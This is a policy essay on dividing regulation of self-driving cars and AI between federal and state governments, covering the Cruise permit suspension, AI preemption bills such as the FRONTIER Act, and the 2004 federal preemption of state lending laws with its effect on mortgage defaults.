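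The federal government first tried to keep the old division. NHTSA's *AV Policy Section II*, a fact sheet on its model policy for states, left licensing, registration, traffic law, insurance and liability to the states. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 A Vision for Safety* said that the agency regulates design and performance, while the states regulate "the human driver and vehicle operations". Without a human driver, the states lost much of what they had regulated. Federal rules also had a gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), federal standards are designed mainly around vehicles that people drive. They cover brakes and mirrors but contain no driving test for software.

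California filled that gap by requiring permits for self-driving cars. Under rules that took full effect in 2018, its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides who may carry paying passengers. The DMV permits go to the manufacturer. In the terms of the federal-state proposal, California licenses a developer because the developer is also the driver.

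The best-known use of that power came in 2023. In August the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. On October 2 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It declared the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because officials remembered seeing video only up to the first stop. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor connection may have interrupted the video and that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging.

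Licensing let the state suspend Cruise in 22 days without a trial, and act on the company's candor as well as the car's driving. Within days Cruise halted driverless service everywhere, and in November it recalled 950 cars across the country to change how the software behaved after a crash. Fu and Phillips-Robins count self-driving cars among the fields where local experimentation can serve everyone well. The Cruise case supports their view in that a state can act quickly and knows its own streets. But the case fails the local variation test, because the software fault that California found also affected cars in Texas and Arizona.

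States have continued to extend their traditional role of regulating drivers to driverless vehicles. A California law that takes effect on July 1, 2026, lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and in 2025 the state's motor vehicle department proposed issuing permits for driverless heavy trucks. Texas had required almost nothing in advance, but in 2025 its legislature voted to require state authorization for commercial driverless service.

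Other local rules don't require changes to the software. A bill in Washington, D.C., would have allowed driverless taxis by 2028, with a cap of 200 cars per company and 800 in all, according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. A council committee voted it down in November 2026, with members citing motorcades, protests and crowded streets. A fleet cap passes all the tests for a local rule because city officials know the streets, the congestion affects city residents, and the same car can run unchanged in Phoenix.

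The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, one of two main bills Congress has considered, would require manufacturers of self-driving cars to write a safety case (a set of claims, backed by arguments and evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk). The safety case would have to explain how the car can obey state and local traffic law. This is a neat way to divide the duties, because states would keep writing the rules of the road and the federal standard would require manufacturers to build cars that can follow them.

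Under the bill's preemption clause, once a manufacturer "develops" a safety case, no state could prohibit it from selling the vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce. States would lose that power even if the federal government had not approved or read the document, whereas preemption in *Riegel* followed federal review.

The bill as printed by the U.S. Congress also lists the powers that states would keep, including traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion management and insurance. Operating permits are not on the list. If a state refused a company a permit, the state would argue that it had regulated traffic, and the company would argue that the state had blocked a sale or introduction "in part". States could no longer require manufacturers to report crashes to them, except under a rule identical to the federal one. The federal deadline would be at least 30 days after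 a crash. If that had been the law in 2023, Cruise's crash report would have been due on November 1 at the earliest, eight days after California suspended the company.

The bill has not advanced since winter. The subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on February 10 (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her name and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

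A narrower plan for trucks, part of a highway bill called the BUILD America 250 Act, did better in committee. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May. According to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, the manufacturer would have to show that its truck drives at least as safely as a human-driven one. Anyone driving remotely or standing by to take over would need a commercial driver's qualifications and license, and a truck carrying placarded hazardous materials would need a human operator on board. The full House never voted on the bill, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* Land Line expects Congress to extend the existing highway law into 2027 and is unsure whether the next Congress will start from the same text.

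### Five hard cases for AI

AI companies and products often fall on both sides of the line between developer and deployer, and robotaxis are an extreme case. The tests give usable answers in most other cases, though not always the answers that the labels suggest.

**A deployer that fine-tunes a model.** Under Ball's draft statute, a human-resources firm that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions counts as a developer. Under the tests, it should be responsible for what it changed, because it chose the hiring data and knows what was in it, and because the modified model affects only its own customers. It can't sensibly be held responsible for dangerous knowledge the model already had. If the firm's customers are local employers, a state can regulate the modification without affecting anyone else's product.

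States could regulate most fine-tuning, but fine-tuning that removes safeguards calls for a federal rule because the altered model is dangerous wherever it is used. Federal law already prohibits repair shops, dealers and rental companies from knowingly disabling a vehicle's required safety equipment, even though they didn't build the vehicle. Congress could likewise prohibit anyone from removing safeguards that federal law requires in AI models.

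**A developer that runs its own chatbot.** OpenAI trains models and offers them directly to the public, so it is both a developer and a deployer. The law can assign duties by activity, which avoids having to classify the company as one or the other. Congress did this with electricity. Bullock describes how the Federal Power Act of 1935 gave federal regulators authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and left retail sales to the states. A company that did both kinds of business answered to both federal and state regulators.

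A state could then require a chatbot to tell users in that state that it is a machine, because the company can add the notice to its app without retraining the model. A rule about which answers the model learns to give would belong to Congress. The boundary will produce disputes. Companies can change much of a chatbot's behavior with written instructions that accompany each conversation, and these can easily differ by state. But a developer that wants to avoid state rules will tend to attribute every behavior to training.

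Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, to automate AI research, possibly with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. In such cases, only the developer has the relevant information and the ability to act, there is no local customer, and the worst outcomes would be national. These conditions favor placing a federal duty on the developer.

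A state that copied Colorado's definition of "deploys" but dropped the words "high-risk" would cover any use of AI, and could end up licensing a laboratory's research tools by mistake. If the laboratory uses its own model to screen job applicants, however, it is an employer like any other, and the applicants need the same protection.

**An agent acting in many states.** An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. Suppose a company in Ohio uses an agent running on servers in Oregon to negotiate rent for a tenant in Georgia with a landlord in Texas. The agent could harm the tenant or the landlord, so Georgia and Texas have the best claims to regulate it. Oregon has almost no claim, since the company could easily move the servers to another state.

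States could regulate AI agents as they do drivers, by separating permission from conduct. One state would license the company, and the agent would follow the law of the place where each affected person is. But a driver can see a state line, while an agent may not know where the landlord is. The operator could ask, or apply the strictest rule to everyone. If most operators apply the strictest rule, the local variation test fails after all, and the case for a federal conduct rule on that point gets stronger.

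Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or fix the copies. The developer has to prevent whatever harm it can before release, so the federal duty has to apply at that point. A company that later uses the model has no contract under which to demand information, and if the developer is abroad or anonymous, the company may have nobody to ask.

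The deployer then bears more of the burden, because it has to test the system for its own purpose or pay an integrator to do so. This costs more than reading a supplier's test results, and small businesses will find it hardest to afford, but otherwise nobody would check the system at all.

### Regulating developers through their customers

A state that may not regulate developers can try to reach them through the businesses it licenses. Suppose Congress reserves the testing of frontier models to a federal agency, and a state then requires every licensed deployer to use only models that have passed a test the state wrote. Formally, the condition binds hospitals and employers, but they cannot make a model pass, so they can only buy from developers whose models have passed. If the state is large enough, developers will take the test. If ten states each wrote their own test, they would recreate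 the patchwork that the federal law was meant to end.

The wording of current proposals leaves room for state licensing of deployers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House discussion draft that would preempt state laws on how companies build models but preserve rules on how people use them. A license condition for deployers is, on its face, a rule about use.

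The Supreme Court has rejected this tactic before. Air quality officials in the Los Angeles area once required operators of vehicle fleets to buy cleaner models, although federal law reserved emissions standards for new vehicles to the federal government. The officials argued that they were regulating only buyers. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast* (2004), the Court disagreed by eight to one, because a rule can be an emissions standard even if it applies to buyers. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), it unanimously struck down a California sales ban that in effect regulated federally inspected slaughterhouses. The pork law in *Ross* survived because no federal statute displaced it.

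Those cases depended on the wording of particular statutes, so drafters of an AI law should not count on the same result. They also should not forbid every license condition that affects a developer. For example, a state might require a hospital to check, on its own records, how often a chart-summarizing system leaves out an allergy. Some developers will lose sales because their models do badly, but the requirement is still ordinary regulation of a user. The hospital has the records and can run the check, and if the system fails, it can have nurses review each summary or stop using the system.

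The workable distinction is whether a deployer could meet the condition with any model that satisfies federal law, by changing how it sets up, supervises or limits the system. If it could, the condition regulates the deployer. If the condition can be met only by changing the model, or by a test of the model that has nothing to do with the deployer's use, the state is regulating the developer. A clause along these lines would put the distinction into law:

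> If a federal test or standard for a frontier model is in effect, no State may require a different one on the same subject, either directly or as a condition of a license to use the model. A State may require a deployer to show that a system is fit for the deployer's own use, and to obtain and consider federal test results.

The opening words follow the vehicle statute, which preempts state standards only when a federal standard is in effect on the same aspect of performance. If the federal agency never writes a test for cyberattacks, for example, states remain free to act. Congress could also copy the statute's exception for a government's own purchases, which would let a state set stricter terms for the AI its agencies buy.

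Developers could abuse such a clause by claiming that any condition that costs them sales is a model standard in disguise. Placing the burden of proof on the challenger would help. Congress could also leave the clause out and wait, which is closer to Bullock's approach. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that Congress overrode Vermont's labeling rule for genetically modified food less than a month after the rule took effect. They say this worked because experts thought the rule was misguided and other states seemed ready to follow. Congress might not respond the same way to a sensible-looking model test from one big state, and developers would already have built their testing around it by the time Congress decided.

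## Writing the federal law as a minimum, a maximum or a mixture

A federal law that imposes duties on developers also has to settle what happens to state laws on the same subjects. Congress can write its rules as a floor, as a ceiling, or as a ceiling on only a few named subjects. It can add an expiry date or a savings clause to any of these. In older statutes, the Supreme Court has interpreted all these devices except the expiry date, sometimes in ways a reader of the text would not expect.

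### How each choice can fail

A federal minimum protects the public if the federal rule is too weak. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply. But companies would continue to face different rules in different states. A court could also strike down a stricter state rule if it obstructed a federal purpose. In *Geier*, the airbag case, the statute described federal vehicle standards as minimums, but the Court still barred a suit that would have required more than the minimum. Congress can reduce this risk by stating in the act that a stricter state rule does not obstruct its purposes.

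A ceiling gives companies one rule to follow, but broad wording can displace state laws that Congress did not object to. The Airline Deregulation Act barred state laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes and services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this wording barred states from using their ordinary consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, even though the states had not tried to set fares. The Act also had a general savings clause preserving existing legal remedies, but the Court held that it could not override the specific preemption clause.

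*Morales* also shows the limits of savings clauses. These clauses reassure state officials, and they help a court when they name particular kinds of law. But a general statement that other remedies survive may do little to protect state law once a company shows that the preemption clause covers the case.

Limiting the federal maximum to named subjects puts less state law at risk, but companies and states will argue over whether a given law falls within a subject. The federal railroad safety statute handles this problem better than most statutes. States may regulate a matter until the federal government issues a rule "covering" it, so a state loses power only where a federal rule actually applies. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a widow sued after a train killed her husband at a crossing in Georgia. The Supreme Court held that federal speed limits displaced her claim that the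 train was going too fast. Federal rules on warning devices did not displace her claim that the crossing lacked proper warnings, because those rules did not apply to that crossing.

An expiry date makes Congress reconsider preemption, which is attractive when nobody knows what AI will be like in five years. But temporary preemption can become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban several times and removed its expiry date in 2016. Drafters also tend to overlook whether a state can punish a company after preemption expires for what it did while preemption was in force. If the clause only forbids states to *enforce* their laws during that period, a state could argue that the conduct was always unlawful and sue the day after the period ends.

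### Three federal texts and the laws they would displace

Members of Congress have used most of these devices in the past two years. The last row of the table shows a revision that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced in November 2026.

| Text | State laws it would displace | Expiry | Federal duties it would create |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Any that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | After ten years | None |
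| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | After three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Those that put "new substantive obligations" on developers, on three subjects | None | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, obedience to emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Those less protective than the federal law | Not announced | Those of July, with more incident reporting and rules on AI that helps build AI |

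The moratorium covered state laws on both building and using AI. Nebraska, for example, bars insurers, who are deployers, from denying medical care solely on an algorithm's advice. Because that law regulates an automated decision system, Nebraska could not have enforced it until 2035, and patients would have had no federal rule in its place. A state license for deployers would also have been unenforceable.

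*The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) describes the Senate's version as a provision that would have taken funding away from states that enforced AI rules. That approach avoids the constitutional bar on giving orders to state legislatures, since a state can refuse the money. It also affects states unevenly, because a rich state can afford to keep its laws and a poor one may not. The Senate rejected the provision 99 to 1 on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

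Rep. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to separate the development of AI models from their use in a discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026. The draft would have preempted laws aimed at model development, but not general laws, common law remedies or laws on AI's use or deployment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, adds that states would have kept authority over activities "at or after a model's deployment".

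California's AB 2013 shows how hard that line is to apply. The law has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Saxena, Trahan's office told reporters that the draft would displace the law, presumably because choosing data is part of building a model. California could reply that the duty arises when a developer offers a system to Californians, which is deployment. The draft's wording allows either reading. Trahan's office also said that the draft would federalize the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override state frontier laws. Her office is the better guide to the sponsors' intent, but a judge would start from the text.

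The draft's expiry date gave the states less than it appeared to. If Congress had enacted the draft in January 2027, Illinois could not have required its first audits until January 2030, two years late. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the federal transparency and audit duties would have lapsed on the same day as the preemption unless Congress renewed them. The states would then have regained their powers just as the federal rules ended, and would have had to restart their programs after a three-year gap.

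### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced on July 23, replaced "development" with a list of subjects and dropped the expiry date. Section 9 covers what developers must disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits them and which incidents they report (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could not "adopt or enforce" any law on those subjects that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers. AB 2013 would probably survive, because its summaries of training data do not concern catastrophic risk.

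The bill does not define "new", and the Illinois audit shows why it should. Illinois's governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and the first audits fall due in 2028. A court could take "new" in at least three ways:

- It could mean any obligation that a state creates after the federal act passes. Illinois would keep its audit, because its law came first, though a company could argue that a duty starting in 2028 is new when it starts.
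- It could mean any obligation that goes beyond the federal ones. The federal bill also requires a yearly compliance audit of large developers, so Illinois could keep the parts of its audit that duplicate the federal one and lose the parts that add something. That would preserve the paperwork and remove the protection.
- It could mean any obligation that did not exist before legislators began to regulate frontier AI. The whole audit would fall.

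The sponsors evidently meant to displace the existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names California's, New York's and Illinois's. But a court that follows the statute's plain wording may give the summary little weight. Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new" or writing "whether enacted before or after this Act".

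If the clause does displace existing laws, it would do so from the day of enactment, because Section 9 has no delayed start. Large developers would have a year from that day to publish their federal safety plans. California already requires such plans, but for up to twelve months nobody could enforce a duty to have one. The railroad wording would avoid this gap, since a state would lose its rule only when a federal one replaced it.

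The preemption clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. The duties begin at 10²⁶ training operations, but the clause protects any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless it is solely a deployer. If someone stole the weights of a protein-design model trained with a tenth of that computation, the act would not require the company to report the theft to the federal government. A state could not require a report either, because the clause covers theft of weights from any AI model. The heading for this subject refers to "Frontier AI", so a state could argue for a narrower reading. Limiting the clause to companies that have federal duties would make that argument unnecessary.

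In another respect the clause covers too little for its own purpose. A state law that forbade releasing any model above a stated level of danger would not concern disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Under Section 9's wording, a state could therefore ban a model outright even though it could not require the developer to publish a safety plan. The developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with Section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and might win. But Section 8 limits only other federal officials' power to act on that ground and doesn't mention the states.

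Connecticut's protection for employees who report dangers would also survive, since whistleblowing is not among the three subjects. That protection matters more now because the July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower provision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that employees would have no channel for reporting violations of the bill.

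The savings clause preserves four kinds of state law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for deployers and users, laws that protect minors, and rules for a state government's own AI. State licensing of deployers depends on the second. Ohio, for example, could license employers that use AI to score résumés, provided it put no substantive obligation on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A company might argue, weakly, that this proviso separately bans every kind of developer rule, including one on bias testing that has nothing to do with catastrophe. The argument is weak because the preemption covers only the three subjects and a savings clause does not normally remove state powers. Congress could rule out that reading by adding one sentence to the bill.

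### Trahan's revision

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption". The federal act would override state laws that are less protective and leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reports that she has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting. Developers would have new disclosure and audit duties when they use AI systems to build later models with few people involved, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

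The change gives up the single national standard that the sponsors had promised. In July, Trahan said that the bill would give companies "a single, clear national standard to build on", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Under a floor, a company would have a common minimum but would still have to track every stricter state law.

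Courts or officials would also have to decide which laws are more protective, and two laws can each be stricter in different ways. Under the July bill, a developer is large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. In Illinois, the only test is whether revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would therefore be large only in Illinois, while one with $200 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be large only under the federal bill.

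Illinois also requires yearly checks that a developer is following its own plan. The federal bill would require the same of large developers. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessment, at least every six months, of whether the plan is good enough. If a court compared the two laws as wholes, it could find the federal one more protective and strike down all of Illinois's. If it compared them provision by provision, Illinois's audit requirement would still apply to the company that the federal bill doesn't cover. The statute should specify which comparison applies and who makes it, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 does for consumer finance.

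A federal minimum that removes weaker state laws could also encourage states to tighten their rules just to keep receiving reports. If the federal deadline for incident reports were seven days, it would displace California's 15-day rule but not New York's 72-hour rule. California could then keep receiving reports by shortening its deadline to six days. States could end up competing on strictness, even though a copy of each report would meet most of their needs.

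Congress could avoid this by treating the paperwork and the substance differently. Most of the burden from the existing frontier laws is duplicate filing, so a ceiling on filing would remove much of it, and a floor on everything else would leave the stricter protections in place. The clause might read:

> A developer that reports an incident under this Act need not file a separate report with any State. The Under Secretary shall send a copy at once to each State that asks for one. A State may require the developer to report sooner, to report other incidents, or to undergo further audits, and such a requirement does not obstruct the purposes of this Act.

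A company would send one report to one office, by the shortest deadline that applied to it. This would address the complaint about repeated forms and keep the states informed, but it would not resolve the broader objection to one strict state setting the standard for the country.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. As of September 9, the U.S. House of Representatives had only referred it to two committees. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, but there was no sign of one by the end of that month. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will die, and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. The November elections improved her position, because Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by the count of Lau and colleagues. But Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and even those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed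 to override a veto. President Trump's administration has asked Congress to limit state AI laws, and a floor would protect the strongest of them.

### Who wants which clause

The White House's March framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the framework also opposed a new federal body to write AI rules, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. States would keep their general laws, their zoning power and control over their own use of AI. The framework would remove other state rules without proposing much to replace them. That makes it closer to the moratorium than to the FRONTIER Act, which would create an under secretary with power to write binding minimum requirements.

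OpenAI's June blueprint makes a stronger case, based on risks that cross state lines and on classified federal knowledge. That case supports federal control of tests for weapons capabilities, but it doesn't justify barring states from requiring published safety plans or prompt incident reports, since neither depends on secret information.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association wants uniformity on a much wider range of subjects. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on December 1 that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is a harmonized national approach. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports his best example, laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. Those requirements do contradict each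 other, and the frontier laws contain no contradiction of that kind. But the example comes from online safety law, and the FRONTIER Act, the bill that came closest to the association's goal, would not have solved the problem because its savings clause would leave states free to legislate on age verification. Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organizations in July, and the association was not among them.

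Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some may withdraw from states where compliance is difficult. This is a fair point about rules for deployers, which are often small. It is a weak argument against the heaviest duties in the frontier laws, which don't apply to small companies.

Among those who want federal regulation, opinion depended on how much state law Congress would preempt in exchange. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He still judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption, meaning that he thought it would be worse than passing no law. The July bill addressed part of that criticism. Nat Purser, whom Capitol Releases quotes in support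 of the bill, had been uneasy about the June draft and praised the new version's "narrower preemption". Others opposed the whole exchange. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wants Congress to find the strongest protections in state law and match them. Its director, Alan Butler, argued on the same panel as Schruers that a strong enough federal law would become the common standard without a broad preemption clause, and that courts could resolve any direct contradictions as they arose. One practical advantage is that states have less reason to legislate once Congress has done what they wanted. But this approach relies on Congress to keep the standard high, and a company would have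 to litigate each contradiction separately, which takes years.

State legislators mostly fear that companies would exploit loose wording. 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter on June 16 against the draft's three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The warning was reasonable, because Section 9 allows many readings even after the sponsors narrowed it. A company could benefit without winning such a case, since a state attorney general with a small budget may drop an investigation rather than spend years arguing over preemption.

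One of the signers was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill failed after the White House opposed it. At the December panel, he said of the freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. He also plans to reintroduce his bill, which required safety plans and incident reports for frontier models. The two positions are compatible if states act only until Congress does. Under the July version of Section 9, Utah could not have enforced those requirements, but it could have kept the bill's child protection plans because the savings clause preserves laws for minors. Under the November revision, the rest of the bill would also survive wherever it was stricter than the federal law.

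### Attempts to displace state law without a statute

While Congress debated, the Trump administration tried to displace state AI laws with the powers it already had. On December 11, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, which set up the Justice Department's task force, used broadband grants as leverage, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. Butler argued four days after the signing that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Whether the grant statute allows the administration to withhold the grants is a separate question that a court would have to decide.

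The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each sued over Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower version on May 14, 2026. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed reservations about the original law on the day he signed it, as the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) recounts, and the legislature had already postponed it. Because the courts never reached the merits, the episode established nothing about federal power over other states' laws.

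The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, took a different approach on July 1, when its members voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. Colorado had by then been without its AI law for nearly seven weeks, but the proposal stated that a law like it is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

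The sentence is hard to dispute as a statement of doctrine, because a state law that conflicts with federal law always gives way. But the commission would have to show an actual conflict, with an example of a state rule that forced a company to mislead its customers or blocked something federal law was meant to achieve. The commission's main statute forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and an employer can check its résumé software for discrimination without deceiving anyone.

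EPIC replied in its comments of July 31 that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". An agency can sometimes displace state law by issuing a binding regulation under powers Congress gave it, but a policy statement is only the agency's opinion, and courts decide how much weight to give it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared in the preamble to a regulation that its approval of a drug's label barred certain state lawsuits. The Supreme Court did not defer to that declaration, partly because the agency had not given the public a chance to comment and had reversed its earlier position without a reasoned explanation. The FTC avoided the first fault by asking for comments, but it would still have to persuade a judge that the conflict exists.

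No court is known to have held that federal law preempts a state AI law. The nearest recent ruling concerned free speech. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn real people's photographs into sexual images, and xAI sued three days before the ban took effect on August 1, 2026, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. The judge found that xAI had not shown a threat of irreparable harm and faulted it for waiting three months to sue. A court could also refuse to suspend a state AI law that a company challenges on preemption grounds, and the company would then have to comply with the law until it won.

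## What happened when federal banking rules displaced state lending laws

In 2004 a federal agency exempted national banks from most state mortgage laws, including recent ones against abusive loans, and put little in their place. Many of the banks' competitors remained under state law, so researchers could later compare the two groups. Their findings are relevant to any plan to remove state AI rules before federal ones are working.

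### Two kinds of bank charter

A bank needs a charter, which is a government's permission to operate. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* explains that banks can apply to a state authority or to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department. This choice is known as the dual banking system. The OCC supervises banks with federal charters, which are called national banks. A state bank is supervised by its own state and by a federal agency, usually the one that insures its deposits.

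A bank's charter also affects which laws apply to it. National banks must follow much ordinary state law, such as contract law, but the National Bank Act displaces state laws that interfere too much with the powers Congress gave them. A bank that dislikes its state's rules can apply to switch to a national charter. The OCC has a reason to welcome the switch, because its budget comes from fees on the banks it supervises. Some scholars, including Butler and Macey in *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System*, doubt that the state and federal systems compete as much as this suggests.

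Many mortgage lenders are independent companies rather than banks, and they take no deposits and need no bank charter. They typically borrow money, lend it to home buyers and sell the loans to investors. In the early 2000s, states were their main regulators.

### From Georgia's law to the Supreme Court

North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999. State laws of this kind restricted features that can trap a borrower, such as a penalty for paying off an expensive loan early, and some required lenders to check that the borrower could afford the payments. Congress had passed a similar law in 1994, but it applied only to loans with very high interest or fees. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) reports that the federal law covered virtually no loans made during the housing boom. *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel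 and McCoy, 2012) describes states and cities as filling a void that Congress had left.

The Georgia Fair Lending Act, which took effect in October 2002, was among the strictest state lending laws. It let borrowers sue both the original lender and investors who had bought their loans. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's refused to rate securities that contained loans covered by the act, which threatened to cut off much of the funding for Georgia mortgages. The legislature corrected this overreach in March, within six months of the act taking effect, by narrowing investors' liability.

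On August 5, 2003, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) determined that the Georgia Fair Lending Act did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries, which included First Franklin, a lender to borrowers with weak credit. A rule that took effect on February 12, 2004, exempted every national bank from most state laws on mortgage credit. In *The Unwarranted Regulatory Preemption of Predatory Lending Laws*, Bagley (2004) argued that the OCC had exceeded its authority and that courts should strike down the rule.

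The rule still barred national banks from lending mainly on what a home would fetch in foreclosure, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Federal examiners could also object to careless lending. But Ding and colleagues note that federal agencies relied largely on nonbinding guidelines and examinations, which were less strict than the best state laws and harder for outsiders to see.

| Lender | Main supervisor | Did strict state lending laws apply after February 2004? |
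|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | No |
| Mortgage subsidiary of a national bank | OCC | No |
| Federal savings institution | Office of Thrift Supervision | No, since 1996 |
| State bank | The state and a federal agency | Yes, unless the state exempted its own banks to match |
| Independent mortgage company | The state | Yes |

The exemption for subsidiaries reached the Supreme Court in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007). Wachovia Mortgage had registered as a lender in Michigan, but gave up its registration after it became a subsidiary of a national bank. Linda Watters, the state's regulator, told the company it could no longer lend there. The Court ruled five to three for Wachovia. It held that a national bank's mortgage business is subject to the OCC, and not to state licensing, reporting and inspection, even when a subsidiary runs it.

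Supporters of the ruling thought state oversight made little sense in a national credit market. *Protecting Consumers From Consumer Protection* (2007) called state regulation of these subsidiaries "cumbersome, expensive, and, indeed, irrational". The decision probably had little effect on the housing boom, because the market for subprime loans to borrowers with weak credit had already begun to collapse in late 2006. By December 2008, about two million American mortgages were in foreclosure.

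### Did the exemption make loans worse?

Ding and colleagues compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, in states with and without strict lending laws, before and after the rule. They took mortgages that lenders had sold to investors and matched them to federal disclosure data that identified each lender's regulator. The final sample had about 1.1 million loans made from 2002 to 2006 in 47 states. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and 23 percent of the loans met that definition. They adjusted for borrowers' credit scores, local unemployment, house prices and other factors.

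For fixed-rate loans that refinanced an existing mortgage, the calculation went as follows:

1. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 0.65 times as high in a strict-law state as in a state without such a law.
2. After the rule, that ratio rose to about 0.86, an increase of roughly 32 percent.
3. Independent companies' loans in strict-law states also got riskier, by an amount that works out at about 10 percent. These companies were still under state law, so the researchers attributed the change to market conditions.
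4. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20. The researchers concluded that preemption had raised the odds of default by about 20 percent.

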